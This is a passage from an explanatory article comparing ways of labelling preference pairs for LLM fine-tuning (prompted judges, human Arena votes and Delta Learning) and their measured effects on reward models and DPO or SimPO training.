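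Of these explanations, only over-optimisation and the lineage effect have direct experimental support, and that support comes from other settings. A proper test would keep the pairs fixed and change only the labels. If the two annotators agreed on 85% of the pairs, for example, any difference between the trained models would have to come from the remaining 15%, and researchers could read those pairs to see what went wrong. Skywork's weights are public, and Melikidze and colleagues have released their datasets, so another team could run this test without generating new responses.

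### Other comparisons of annotators

The clearest evidence for this kind of reversal comes from Wu and colleagues, who published results showing that their paraphrase-trained reward model scored lower on RewardBench than the standard one but selected better fine-tuning data. They had reason to expect this because best-of-64 selection exploits whatever superficial features a reward model responds to, and they had made their model less sensitive to wording.

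In 2024, SimPO, an alternative to DPO, scored better on chat benchmarks after its developers replaced the annotator PairRM, a small ranking model, with the larger ArmoRM. This shows that the choice of annotator matters, but it isn't evidence about prompted judges, because both annotators had been trained to judge.

In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) compared a prompted judge, Gemini 3 Flash, with human voters. They used 155,577 pairs of responses from Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, where users had voted for one of the two. Gemini 3 Flash chose the same response as the user in 68.1% of pairs. Ties were excluded, so chance agreement is 50%.

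Switching from human votes to Gemini's verdicts would reverse the other 32% of the labels. Gemini was not necessarily wrong about those pairs, because each label records one visitor's vote and people often disagree about such pairs. Some voters may have preferred an answer that looked better but contained a mistake.

Driss and colleagues then trained small reward models on both kinds of label. A model trained on 45,000 human-labelled pairs predicted votes on expert-level prompts better than one trained on 110,000 pairs labelled by Gemini. Mixing the two sets was no better than using the human labels alone, but the mixture did better when the researchers weighted each training example to improve predictions on about 3,000 trusted pairs. A developer with a small set of reliable labels might therefore benefit more from synthetic labels by weighting them individually than by treating them all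 equally.

The test favours human labels because the expert-level votes also came from Arena users. It measures how well a reward model predicts votes. The researchers did not fine-tune a chat model on either set of labels, so the experiment doesn't show which set would have produced the better chat model.

### Delta Learning: labels without a judge

Delta Learning, which Geng and colleagues proposed in 2025, needs no annotator. A large and a small model from the same family both answer each prompt, and the large model's response always counts as the chosen one. The idea is that the quality gap between the responses matters more than how good either one is. The developers of the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 have used the method.

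Melikidze and colleagues tested it with Qwen3 32B as the large model and Qwen3 0.6B as the small one. After DPO, the Tulu model gained 13.7 points, more than with any method that used the 235-billion-parameter judge. Part of this lead comes from AlpacaEval 2. On the other three tests, the average gain was 7.7 points, compared with 8.3 for DRTS, and that difference is too small to show that either method is better.

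The 32B model must sometimes give the worse answer, in which case Delta Learning mislabels the pair. Evidently DPO can tolerate these errors when the typical gap in quality is large. The Qwen judge rated the chosen responses 4.5 on average and the rejected ones 2.9. Most competent judges would agree on most labels for such unequal pairs, so a more accurate annotator would correct few of them. Accuracy should matter more when the two responses are close in quality, as they often are under random selection.

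A reward model trained on the same data gained only 10.0 points on RewardBench 2, compared with 27.8 for one trained on random pairs. The team blames a lack of variety, since every pair contains responses from the same two models. A reward model can fit such data by learning to recognise the 0.6B model's writing, which doesn't help it compare two responses from strong models.

Delta Learning also lost its lead when the team replaced DPO with other training methods. With SimPO, it gained 14.5 points, compared with 18.1 for DRTS and 16.6 for random pairs. Delta Learning also requires a model family whose large model is clearly better than its small one at the task. For specialised subjects or less common languages, a developer would first have to check this, which again requires a judge.
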